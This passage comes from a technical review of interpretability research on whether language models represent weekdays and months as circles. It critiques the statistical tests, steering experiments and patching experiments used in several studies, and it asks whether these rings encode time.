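Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes, where a lower score means a better fit. The shapes included a line, a semicircle, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally distant clusters with no order. If the labels run from 0 to 1, the semicircle uses the distance $2\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}|y_i-y_j|)$, and the circle uses $2\sin(\pi\min(|y_i-y_j|, 1-|y_i-y_j|))$. The semicircle puts the two ends as far apart as possible and the circle puts them together, so comparing their scores directly tests whether the representation closes into a loop.

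One test of this method used short stories in which three people did something on different dates. A circle had the lowest stress in all three small models when the question was who did it first, but equally distant clusters had the lowest stress in all three when the question was who was born in a particular season. The method can therefore reject a circle, even for dates, which makes its positive results more convincing.

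Tiblias and colleagues warn, however, that the scores are often close, and the semicircle came second on the date question in two of the three models. They repeated the fit on many different splits of the prompts, ranked the shapes each time, and tested whether the ranks differed consistently. They accepted a shape only if it had the best average and differed significantly from every rival. This shows that the ranking is stable for these prompts, but the difference could still be tiny, because even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough resampling if it is steady.

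The method would need changes before it could be applied to days of the week. Tiblias and colleagues mostly limited the map to three dimensions, which is enough for four equally distant clusters but not for seven. If the days formed a perfect simplex, the map could still turn them into a perfect circle but could not reproduce the simplex, so the circle would fit better. Testing on new sentences about the same seven days would not reveal the error, because the map would place them on the circle just as well. The comparison would need six dimensions, held-out days, or preferably both.

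The labels can also put the first and last items of a cycle at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues, for example, assign 0 to 1 January and 1 to 31 December, which coincide on the circle. This hardly matters with 365 dates, but with the seven days of the week the same scaling would put Sunday on top of Monday. Labels for weekdays should therefore run from 0 to 6/7 in steps of 1/7. Their collection includes a stepwise circle that avoids the problem.

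### What two dimensions can establish

Engels and colleagues supported their evidence for rings with two statistical measures, the separability index and the mixture index. Both assess whether a plane of activations is a single two-dimensional feature or a combination of simpler ones.

The separability index is for combinations of independent properties, such as latitude and longitude. For every rotation of the plane, one can ask how much knowing one coordinate reveals about the other, which is their mutual information $I(a;b)$. The index is the smallest value over all rotations:

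$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b).$$

The index is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. In practice, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information at each one by sorting the points into a 40 by 40 grid.

The mixture index is for features that are never active together. In that case, many points should lie on a line where one of the features is zero. The index is the largest share of points $f$ that fits into a narrow band around any line,

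$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right),$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$. A genuine two-dimensional feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Neither measure can reliably tell a circle from discrete clusters. If the points form seven tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon, then at the least favourable angle one coordinate takes four values, and the other coordinate determines which one. This gives a separability index of about 1.95 bits, so clusters alone can produce a high score. A band can cover two of the seven clusters, for a mixture index of 29%. A thin continuous ring scores lower, at 22%, but a little noise could hide the difference. Engels and colleagues say that continuity would reduce the mixture index further, and they describe the days and months in their plots as clustered at the corners,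 with nothing in between.

The measures also don't use the labels. A heptagon with the days in alphabetical order would get the same scores as one in calendar order, so a high rank isn't evidence of cyclic order. Of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th, and the months 28th. The years don't form a cycle, but they ranked above the months. When the two measures were combined another way, the years ranked 12th and the months 105th. Clusters for the word "such" and the token "B" were also among the top eleven.

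The measures also cannot rule out a simplex of seven names, although the mixture index is supposed to detect simplices. In six dimensions, a flat slice can pass through six of the seven clumps, which would give an index of 86%. But Engels and colleagues computed the index in planes. In most planes, a simplex of seven names looks like seven scattered clumps, and a narrow band may cover only two or three of them, which would give a much lower index.

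Gupta and colleagues tested for discreteness by pushing activations along the fitted ring and measuring how sensitive the model's later computation was at each point. They found seven stretches where a small push had little effect, separated by sensitive boundaries. Their choice of path could have produced this pattern, so they also pushed in other directions and varied the setup, and concluded that the path alone did not explain it. A continuous ring should be about equally sensitive all the way round, so this pattern is better evidence of seven separate states than the shape of any plot.

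### How many orders there are

The number of ways to arrange a set around a circle limits how much evidence its order can provide. There are $n!$ ways to arrange $n$ names in a row. On a circle, the starting point and the direction don't matter, so each arrangement appears $2n$ times in this count, leaving

$$\frac{n!}{2n} = \frac{(n-1)!}{2}$$

distinct cyclic orders.

Four seasons can be arranged around a circle in only 3 different orders, if rotations and reflections count as the same order. A random arrangement is therefore correct a third of the time, so no experiment can reach the usual 5% threshold by showing that the seasons are in the right order, however many prompts it uses. Seven days have 360 possible orders, so a random arrangement is correct 0.28% of the time, and twelve months have 19,958,400.

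These figures assume that the researcher looked at only one plane. Seven centroids have six principal components, whose pairs define 15 planes. If the researcher checks all 15 and reports the best, the chance that at least one shows the days in calendar order is up to 15/360, or about 4%. Accepting an order with one neighbouring pair swapped would raise the number of successful orders from one to eight, even in a single plane.

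Repeating the search in all 32 layers of Mistral 7B gives 480 planes, more than the number of possible orders of the days. The probability of finding calendar order by chance is much lower than that comparison suggests, because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but simple multiplication can't give its value. For months, even a search through all 55 planes in each of 32 layers would succeed by chance less than 0.01% of the time. Calendar order in the months is therefore much stronger evidence of a real cycle than calendar order in the days.

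Engels and colleagues plotted up to four components for each GPT-2 cluster and showed the plane with the clearest circle. Four components give six planes to choose from, which raises the chance of finding the days in order by accident to at most 1.7%. For months, the chance remains negligible. Their search through hundreds of clusters matters less here, because most clusters contain no weekday names and so could not have shown them in order.

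### Repeating the search with shuffled labels

When the chance of a false result is hard to calculate, a permutation null can estimate it. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis, and records the score. Doing this many times gives the range of scores the method produces when the labels are unrelated to the data. Days of the week don't require random shuffling, since a computer can test all 360 circular orders, ignoring starting day and direction.

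The null is fair only if the shuffled data go through the same search and fitting as the real data. Storan and colleagues provide an example with the night sky, where the expected shape is a sphere. They used activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released from Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, for the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They searched the first four principal components for the three-dimensional subspace that best matched the objects' true positions in the sky, then rotated the prediction to fit. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.92.

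They then assigned the objects to random positions 300 times and repeated both the search and the rotation. The average cosine was 0.12, and 95% of the shuffles had a cosine below 0.17. The procedure can therefore produce some agreement even when the positions are random, but far less than 0.92.

For comparison, they built word vectors from four old astronomy books, which mention 39 of the objects often enough to use. Here they took the leading components as they were and fitted only a rotation. The cosine was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. The theory also predicts a finer pattern in the next five components. The word vectors scored 0.39 on this, but shuffled objects scored 0.27 on average, and 5% of shuffles scored above 0.35. The finer pattern is probably there, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it looks from the 0.39 alone.

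The shuffled score is so high because 39 objects don't constrain a five-dimensional rotation much. If Storan and colleagues had kept the rotation fixed while shuffling, the average shuffled score would have been close to zero, and 0.39 would have looked like a strong result. In the language model, with 188 objects, the same finer pattern scored 0.73 against 0.17, although the null there included a search through eight components.

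Even this null could be stricter. Storan and colleagues chose the four books from 24 because, at a 5% significance level, objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text. About one of the 24 books would pass such a test by chance. A null that accounted for this selection would shuffle the positions, select books again from all 24, and then fit the rotation. The language model's result would surely survive this, but the 0.39 from the books might not.

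A permutation null tests only whether the days are represented in some order. Shuffling the labels destroys all order, so an open curve such as a horseshoe would beat the shuffles just as a closed cycle would. To test whether the days form a closed cycle, the researcher needs a null in which they are ordered but open.

Storan and colleagues used a method that could provide one, although they used it to test whether the books scored lower than the model simply because they contain so little text. They generated 1,000 artificial sets of counts, assuming that co-occurrence depended exactly on the angle between two objects, and put each set through the same analysis. The books' score of 0.55 was higher than about 93% of the artificial scores, so the small amount of text is enough to explain the gap.

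The same could be done for the week. One would use the pairs of days that don't cross the boundary between Sunday and Monday to estimate how co-occurrence falls with distance, extend the curve to Monday and Sunday as if they were six days apart, and generate artificial counts from it. For activations, one would place seven centroids along a horseshoe and add the scatter seen between real prompts. If these artificial weeks without a cycle often passed the test for closure, passing it would be little evidence of a real cycle, however well the real days did against shuffled ones.

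## Does a circle of days or months represent time?

A ring can pass every test for closure without representing time. For example, the chords in Bach's chorales form a closed circle because of which chords tend to appear near each other. A ring of weekday names might likewise reflect only the order of a memorized list.

Someone could learn the days of the week in a foreign language as a rhyme without knowing what the words mean. They could work out which word comes three places after another, and they would know that the rhyme starts again after the seventh. But they couldn't say on which days the banks close, because they would have learned the cyclic order but no temporal content. A language model that represents weekdays as a ring could be in the same position.

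If the ring represents time, other time expressions should fall in the right places around it. "Late on Monday" should lie nearer to Tuesday than "early on Monday" does. Moving an activation along the ring should also change the model's answers about time, such as the hour at which it predicts a train will leave. This second prediction is a stronger test, because a word that often appears with two neighbouring names, as "weekend" does with Saturday and Sunday, could end up between them even if the model never uses the ring to answer questions about time.

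### Months without other months

The circle of months might come entirely from phrases like "January and February" or "from March to April". Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the entry for every pair of months in the co-occurrence matrix to zero, as if the two months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed 1,000-dimensional word embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

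The months still formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers left "May" out when computing the principal components because the word has another meaning. The inner products between the month vectors even came close to the co-occurrences the researchers had deleted.

This information must have come from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August. Two months that appear with the same words get similar vectors, even if they never appear together.

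A simplified case shows how this works. Let $B$ be the table of co-occurrences between the months and some helper words, and ignore the co-occurrences among the helpers. The full matrix and its square are then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & B \\ B^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} BB^\top & 0 \\ 0 & B^\top B \end{pmatrix}.$$

The embedding formula given earlier uses the absolute value of each eigenvalue. With enough dimensions, the inner products of the month vectors are therefore the entries of $(BB^\top)^{1/2}$, which are generally not zero, even though the months' own block in $M$ is zero. The entry of $BB^\top$ for two months is the sum, over all helper words, of the product of the two months' co-occurrences with that word. December and January both have high values for "ski", which makes their entry larger. If the helpers' peaks are spread evenly over the year, $BB^\top$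 depends only on the number of steps between two months, and the symmetry argument again gives a circle.

Karkada and colleagues tried this with the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with all month-month entries set to zero. The months came out in the correct order, this time including "May". When they instead used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" as a negative control, which appear about equally with every month, the months had no clear order. This control is well chosen in one respect, because number words have an order of their own, so the result shows that using an ordered set of words isn't enough to put the months in order.

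The error in the reconstructed positions also fell as the researchers added more randomly chosen words, although it fell faster with seasonal words. Many ordinary words are probably slightly seasonal.

The way they chose the seasonal words is a weakness. They gave each word a score

$$s_w = \left|\sum_{m=1}^{12} A_{wm}\,e^{2\pi i m/12}\right|,$$

where $A_{wm}$ measures how closely the vectors of word $w$ and month $m$ are related. The score is high for words whose relation to the months rises and falls once around the calendar, so the selection already uses the order that the experiment is supposed to recover. With the months shuffled, the same score would pick other words, and these would pull the months towards the shuffled order. Real seasonal words would surely do better, but repeating the selection with shuffled months would show by how much. The deletion experiment doesn't have this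 problem, because it uses the whole vocabulary.

Karkada and colleagues also explain why the deletion does so little damage. Suppose that at time of year $t$, word $i$ appears with probability $P_i\,(1+g(t-t_i))$, where $t_i$ is the time at which the word is most common and $g$ describes how its use rises and falls. If two words are related only through the season, then

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\left(1+K(t_i-t_j)\right), \qquad K(\Delta) = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du,$$

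where $T$ is one year. For example, let $g$ be a cosine wave of height 0.5, so that each word is 50% more common than average at its peak. Two words with the same peak then appear together 12.5% more often than chance predicts, and two words with peaks six months apart appear together 12.5% less often. These effects are small, but the eigenvalues they produce grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deletion changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary, so the strongest patterns hardly change.

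A month's position in word embeddings reflects both its place in a list and what people write about at that time of year, which is a modest form of temporal content. The experiment doesn't show how much of the circle comes from seasonal words in ordinary text, where neighbouring months also appear together.

The positions also depend on what people write about. In the same study, the curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars. Elapsed time alone would not explain these kinks.

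It is less clear what this means for language models, because the researchers deleted the co-occurrences only for word embeddings. Doing the same for a language model would require training it on text in which no two months appear close together. A test that needs no retraining could use the southern hemisphere, where January is in summer. If the activation for "January" in a sentence about skiing in New Zealand moved towards July, the ring would carry information about the season. If it stayed where it was, the ring might carry only the calendar position.

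### Early and late on Monday

Engels and colleagues tested whether the space between the names of two days represents the time between them. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took activations from layer 30, and plotted them in the plane of the first two principal components of the day names. The early versions lay towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

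Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. They based this on a plot, but did not measure how large the shifts were or compare them with the effect of phrases unrelated to time.

Gupta and colleagues provided both, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B. They used the prompt "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times and all seven days. The time comes first so that the activation on the day name can depend on it.

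If the ring represented time continuously through the week, each day would take up about 51 degrees and each hour about 2.1. The activation should therefore move about 47 degrees between 1 a.m. and 11 p.m., or roughly 24 degrees to either side of noon. The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues measured was 6.3 degrees, about a quarter of the expected 24.

The activation on the day name contained the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. The first principal component held 19.5% of the total variance, and differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance along it. The ring lay in the plane of the second and third components. When the researchers averaged the activations for each hour, 99.8% of the variation among these averages was outside that plane.

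Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", shifted the days by similar amounts within the plane, so the size of a shift is not evidence that the ring represents time of day.

The direction of the shifts is harder to dismiss. Like Engels and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues found that early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Rain and dust have no natural place before or after noon, so they are a poor control for this pattern. The pattern may weakly reflect time, perhaps because people who write about Monday night often go on to mention Tuesday, but it doesn't show whether the model uses this information.

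### Can the ring change the hour?

To answer that question, Gupta and colleagues used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation on the day name along the ring. They then calculated the average hour the model predicted, counting 625 ways to write a time, such as "7pm" and "19:00". They used twelve sentence openings, chosen from 32 candidates after excluding those for which the model strongly favoured a single hour. Combined with the seven days, these openings gave 84 prompts.

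If the circle represented time, moving halfway from Wednesday to Thursday should make the predicted departure about twelve hours later. Movements of up to half a day changed it by less than 0.02 hours (about 1.2 minutes). Movements of the same length in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours.

A null result like this could mean that the predicted hour doesn't depend on the activation at the day name. To check this, the researchers took the average difference between the activations for late and early times and removed the part that pointed along the ring. Moving the activation by the same distance in this off-ring direction made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign, consistently for all twelve openings. This is a good positive control because it shows that an intervention of the same size at the same token can change the hour.

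The off-ring direction is harder to interpret. It might encode the time of day, or little more than the presence of a word like "late" earlier in the sentence. It can serve as a positive control in either case.

The experiment is strong evidence that this model does not use the ring to represent the time of day. It leaves open whether the ring represents time on the scale of whole days, which is hard to test by steering. If a researcher steers the model from Wednesday to Saturday and it then predicts that offices are closed, the cause may be its associations with the name "Saturday", which steering would activate whether or not the ring represents time. Steering to positions between the named days avoids this problem, but only if the model uses those positions to represent something.

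### Is there anything between the days?

To define positions between the names, Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve $\sigma(u)$ through the seven centroids. For an activation $a$ on day $s$, with centroid $c_s$, they steered to position $u$ by replacing $a$ with

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s.$$

At a point on the curve that corresponds to a named day, this intervention replaces one day's average activation with another's. The points between days are interpolated, and the model may never produce those activations on its own.

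In one experiment, researchers moved the layer 2 activation around the curve of weekdays at constant speed and measured the response at the end of the sentence. Both the layer 28 activation and the model's next-token predictions changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states.

They also measured how sensitive the activation $r$ at layer 28 was to small changes in the steered activation $x$ at layer 2. The matrix $J = \partial r/\partial x$ contains the rate at which each number in $r$ changes with each number in $x$. Along a unit vector $\hat t$, the sensitivity is $\|J\hat t\|$. The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, combines the sensitivities in all directions. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between the days than at the days.

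| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the seven centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, sensitivity was lowest at the seven days whatever the direction of the push. The low regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. But the large contrasts in the table are all for pushes along the ring. In other directions, the difference was modest in Mistral, small in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL. The figures of 3.71 and 6.68 therefore greatly overstate the evidence that the gaps between days are unusual places for the model, and not just places where its response switches from one day to the next.

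The steps might also come from the output vocabulary, which has a token for each day name but none for a point between two days. Gupta and colleagues checked this by removing all fourteen weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the predictions. The response became much smaller but still had seven peaks. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens.

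Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why regions of low sensitivity arise, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that a model produces naturally. They also note that the high sensitivity between days might depend on how they drew the curve. They therefore looked for ordinary sentences that would produce an activation between two days.

A position between two days may represent uncertainty about which day it is. The researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly each favoured one day. If uncertainty moved the activation along the ring, an even split between two days would put it halfway between them at the full radius. If the model averaged the two days, the activation would also be halfway round but closer to the centre, at 62% of the radius for days two apart on an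 evenly spaced ring.

In most cases the activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the sentence became less certain. For pairs of days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed (0.19 of a day's step against 0.22). Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

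This experiment used only Llama-3.1-8B and took activations from the full stop at the end of the sentence. A continuous representation of time would have to appear between neighbouring days, but for those days the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly. Uncertainty is also different from time. A model could place "late on Monday" between two days and still represent "Monday or Tuesday" in some other way.

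The last experiment used ordinary web text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 sixteen-token excerpts, each ending in a weekday name, and used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring. Many activations from the remaining excerpts fell in the gaps between days. The preceding text shifts all seven days together, and the researchers estimated this shift by ending the same excerpt with each of the seven names in turn. After they subtracted it, the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Different contexts moved the whole ring and sometimes changed its size, but hardly rotated it.

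The gaps are therefore empty only relative to the context. Even then, the test is weak evidence about time of day, because English writers often put the time after the day, as in "Monday morning" or "Monday at nine". Every excerpt ended at the day name, so the model's input did not include any time that followed it. The test is better evidence that no other common feature of the preceding text moves the days around the ring.

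### Why steering can look smooth

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They also drew a curve through weekday centroids in Llama-3.1-8B, but moved along it at layer 28 of 32, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". As they moved, the model's answer changed gradually from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday.

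Moving in a straight line between two distant days made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes made words that aren't days more likely than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, presents this as a reason to follow the curve when changing a model's behaviour.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's answers. They used the Hellinger distance between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$,

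$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\|,$$

and added up small steps of it along a second curve, drawn through the average answers. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations did worse, with 0.89 and 0.53.

The two studies probably examined different rings. Gupta and colleagues steered the day named in the sentence, at its own token and near the start of the network, while Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer, at the last token of the question and near the output. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements with the arithmetic questions, they found a stepwise change at the day name in layer 2 and a smooth one at the answer position in layer 28, so the prompts don't explain the difference between the two studies' results.

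The tokens and layers at which steering worked support this explanation. Steering at the day name produced the correct answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but this fell to 0% by layer 22. Steering at the answer position never worked before layer 18, but its success rate reached 83% by layer 31. Near the output, few layers remain to sharpen the difference between two answers, so a gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change in their probabilities. When more than twenty layers remain, the network can turn the same gradual change into an abrupt change from one answer to the other.

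Gupta and colleagues conclude that smooth steering near the output does not show that the underlying representation is continuous. It would not show that the representation is temporal either. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the model divides its probability between two answers rather than naming a time between them, such as "Monday night". Wurgaft and colleagues also found smooth steering for the letters of the alphabet, where the distances had a correlation of 0.999. Letters have an order but no connection with time, so they are a useful negative control, though the researchers included them for another reason.

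Gupta and colleagues accept that the days are arranged in a circle, and none of this evidence suggests otherwise. They dispute only that the arcs between the days mean anything. They also point out that representations of weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete because weekdays are separate units, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. Their steering experiment is the best evidence so far on whether the ring represents time of day, and it suggests that it does not. However, the result comes from a single model in a preprint, so it would be worth replicating in Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues first saw the shifts.

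### Does a direction for time carry over?

A model that represents time in general might use some of the same directions for days, months and decades. If so, an earlier-to-later direction fitted on days should also order months and decades, but not non-temporal lists such as card ranks. Several studies have tested parts of this prediction.

The closest test involves steps around a cycle. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used sentences that name a period, such as January to March, and had models give the end of an equally long period that begins in May. The model has to infer the two-month gap. The researchers averaged over the third month and subtracted the separate effects of the first two. The remainder depended on the first two months jointly and was organised by the gap between them.

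Arora and colleagues report that this relation carries over from one cyclic category to another, for instance from hours to months. But their categories also include musical notes, and "two steps further on" means the same in any cycle. The relation that carries over is therefore a number of steps, which need not involve time. Their control experiments also suggest that word co-occurrence alone can organise pairs of names by the gap between them.

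Other studies deal with time more directly but don't compare these categories.

- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a probe for temporal preference (roughly, how much weight something gives to the near future over the distant future) in the small model Qwen3-4B. The probe learned from texts that only implied a time frame, and also worked on texts that stated one. Its test accuracy reached 99.2% at layer 26, although the direction it used was not visible in the top principal components. A plot of those components could therefore miss temporal content entirely.
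- *Time Travel Engine* (2026) finds that directions for historical periods carry over between English and Chinese. This makes it unlikely that they encode only the vocabulary of one language, but it doesn't show that they would work for weekdays.
- *The Other Mind* (2025) separates three ways in which years can be close to each other: as numbers, in their distance from a reference time, and as strings of characters. The years 1999 and 2000 are neighbours as numbers but share no digits, while 1835 and 1935 differ in one digit and are a century apart. In the ten models tested, probes found the numerical distance in early layers and distance from a reference time in deeper ones.

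Even if a representation carries over to time expressions, that isn't enough to show that it represents time either. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies phrases that set up a situation other than the here and now. It found an eight-dimensional subspace of the activations that controlled how models handled hypothetical phrases, and the same subspace also controlled how they handled temporal, fictional and counterfactual ones. Random subspaces of the same size did much worse. Someone who had tested the subspace only on temporal phrases might have concluded that it represented time.

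None of these experiments fits a direction on days, tests whether it also shifts predictions for months and decades, and checks that it has no such effect on lists unrelated to time. A researcher could start with the off-ring direction that Gupta and colleagues found, adding it to the activation on "March" in "The wedding is in March, on day number" and on "1980s" in "It happened in the 1980s, in the year". If the direction distinguishes later from earlier, the predicted day and year should both rise. As a control, the researcher could add the same direction at "Street" in a sentence such as "She lives on Elm Street, at number". If the house number also rose, the direction would have more to do with large numbers than with time.

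## Does the model compute with the circle?

A model could arrange the days in a ring without using the ring to answer questions. Plots and probes can't detect this, because they only read activations. Researchers find out what a model uses by changing an activation while the model is running and checking whether the answer changes.

### Swapping one day for another

The simplest intervention is patching. Suppose a model completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Wednesday" and "Two days from Friday is" with "Sunday". A researcher runs the Friday prompt and saves the activation on "Friday" at one layer. The researcher then runs the Monday prompt, replacing the activation on "Monday" at that layer with the saved one. If the model now answers "Sunday", the activation at that token and layer determines which day the model counts from.

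A successful swap doesn't show that the model uses a circle. The swap would work just as well in a model that stored the days as seven unrelated vectors and looked up each answer in a table with 49 entries, because it only requires different days to have distinguishable activations.

A swap may not isolate the day. The duration comes before the day in these prompts, so the activation on "Friday" might already contain the finished answer. Researchers can test this with a donor prompt that has a different duration. When they patch the "Friday" activation from "Four days from Friday is" into a prompt with a duration of two days, the model should answer "Sunday" if only the day moved and "Tuesday" if the whole answer did.

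### Replacing only the circle

Engels and colleagues used a narrower intervention. They fitted their circular probe to the first five principal components of the activations on the day name, which gave them a plane. They then moved the activation to the new day's ideal point in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. With the projection of the average written out (the printed formula leaves it implicit), the new activation is

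$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^\top P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(j') - P\,W\bar{x}\big).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, $W$ extracts the five components, $P$ is the probe, $P^{+}$ turns a point in the plane back into five components, and $j'$ is the new day. The activations at the other tokens do not change. The only information about the day left at this token is a pair of coordinates, so the intervention tests whether those two numbers are enough.

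They ran this on all 49 weekday questions with six replacement days each, and on all 144 month questions with eleven replacement months each, in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They compared it with three baselines: patching only the five components from a real run, patching the whole activation, and replacing the whole activation with the average. They measured the original answer's logit (the number a model gives a token before converting these numbers into probabilities) minus the new answer's. The difference is negative when the new answer has the higher logit.

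In early layers, the two coordinates worked almost as well as the whole activation. They usually worked better than the five components from a real run, but that comparison is uneven because the five-component patch leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, which may still identify the original day.

The effect disappeared at around layers 15 to 17. By then the model has copied the day to the last token of the prompt, so a change at the day's own token comes too late.

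The labels helped to choose this plane, a weakness of the probe noted earlier. Engels and colleagues largely avoided this weakness in a second experiment, which repeated the intervention in Mistral 7B with the plane they had found by clustering autoencoder features without using the day labels. They still fitted a probe inside the plane, but a linear map of a plane can't rearrange points on a ring. At layer 8, the average score was −2.01, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 in favour of the new answer over the old one. The ordinary probe scored −2.58, or roughly 13 to 1.

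The clustered plane from layer 8 also worked better than the ordinary one when applied at layer 6. It scored −2.32, while the ordinary plane scored 0.029, which is no effect. The ordinary probe had probably fitted features specific to layer 8.

Next, they set the activation at layer 5 of Mistral to each point on a grid of 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles, and recorded the model's top answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle. They took this as a sign that the model encodes the day in the angle, but a simple lookup would produce the same pattern. Suppose later layers score each day $k$ by how far the point lies in that day's direction, $r\cos(\theta-\theta_k)$. The distance $r$ multiplies all seven scores equally, so the top-scoring day depends only on the angle $\theta$, and the plane divides into seven wedges.

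These experiments are good evidence that a point in the plane can set the day Mistral counts from, but they don't show that the model then counts by rotating that point around the circle.

### A patch in the wrong place

In the independent project on Manifund, the applicant first patched only the last token of the prompt, but the answer didn't change to match the donor prompt. The applicant concluded that the model could bypass that position and moved the patch to the day or month name.

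Other work supports the change of position. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, compared the two positions in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They added the difference between two members' centroids at the name, and the difference between the average activations for two answers at the last token. Changes at the name had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changes at the last token in the last third. They found the same division for months, days and clock times, and when they changed the number word instead of the month.

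We should expect a null result at the last token in early layers, whether or not the model uses the ring. A null result would be surprising in the last few layers, because the activation there nearly determines the answer. The application doesn't specify which layers the failed attempt covered.

Patching at the name made the model give the donor's answer 83–100% of the time through the early and middle layers. A control with random directions scored exactly 0% at every layer. This is a weak control, since nobody would expect a random push to produce the donor's specific answer. It is also unclear from the application whether the random pushes were as large as the real ones. The patching result is still convincing evidence that the name's activation carries the day or month, which agrees with Engels and colleagues.

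### Why rotating the plane may have failed

The applicant then tested the circle by rotating the activation within the two-dimensional plane, without a donor. If the days lie on a flat ring, rotating by two-sevenths of a circle should change Monday to Wednesday. The rotation produced the right answer in 0 of 60 attempts, as did rotation by a deliberately wrong angle. The applicant took this as evidence that the code isn't two-dimensional.

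The apparent conflict with the success of Engels and colleagues may come from how the two interventions treat the rest of the activation. Engels and colleagues set it to its average. The application doesn't mention doing this, and a plain rotation would leave everything outside the plane unchanged and still identifying Monday.

Even for the invented week, which is perfectly cyclic, the result of a rotation test can depend on how the researcher treats the four dimensions outside the main plane. Suppose later layers pick the day whose centroid is nearest. If the researcher sets those four dimensions to their average, a rotation in the main plane always gives the right day. If the researcher leaves them unchanged, a rotation by one day moves Monday to a point 0.54 from Monday's centroid and 0.84 from Tuesday's, so the answer is still Monday. A rotation by two days gives Thursday instead of Wednesday,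 and only a rotation by three days gives the right day.

There are other possible reasons for the difference.

- The plane may have been the wrong one. In GPT-2 the weekday ring appears in the second and third components, so rotating the first two would not turn it.
- The applicant counted correct answers, while Engels and colleagues averaged a difference between two scores. The new answer can beat the old one and still lose to a third day.
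- The models may differ. The application doesn't say which of the applicant's two models produced which result.

Random guessing among seven days would miss all 60 times only about once in 10,000 tries, so the rotation didn't just scramble the days. It may have left the original answer in place, as in the invented week, or led the model to answer with something other than a day name. Because the right and wrong angles both failed completely, comparing them is uninformative. A positive control would put a real donor's coordinates into the same plane and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If that also failed, the method would be too weak to detect a two-dimensional code.

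### A rotation for any order

After this failure, the applicant fitted a single rotation in all $n-1$ principal components (six for days, eleven for months). With this rotation and no donor activation, the model gave the right answer 100% of the time for days and 85% for months. With activations patched from a real donor, it gave the right answer 100% of the time for days and 82% for months.

This isn't enough to show that the code is rotational. A simplex of seven days, as noted earlier, has such a rotation for every order. Even when the distances are unequal, a linear map can send each member to the next in almost any set of names, whatever the order. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the centroids after subtracting their average, so that they add up to zero, and assume that any $n-1$ of them are independent. Choose any cyclic order, and let $s(j)$ be the member that follows $j$. Since the first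 $n-1$ centroids are independent, exactly one linear map $A$ on the space they span sends each of them to its successor. The last centroid then follows automatically:

$$A x_n = -\sum_{j<n} A x_j = -\sum_{j<n} x_{s(j)} = x_{s(n)}.$$

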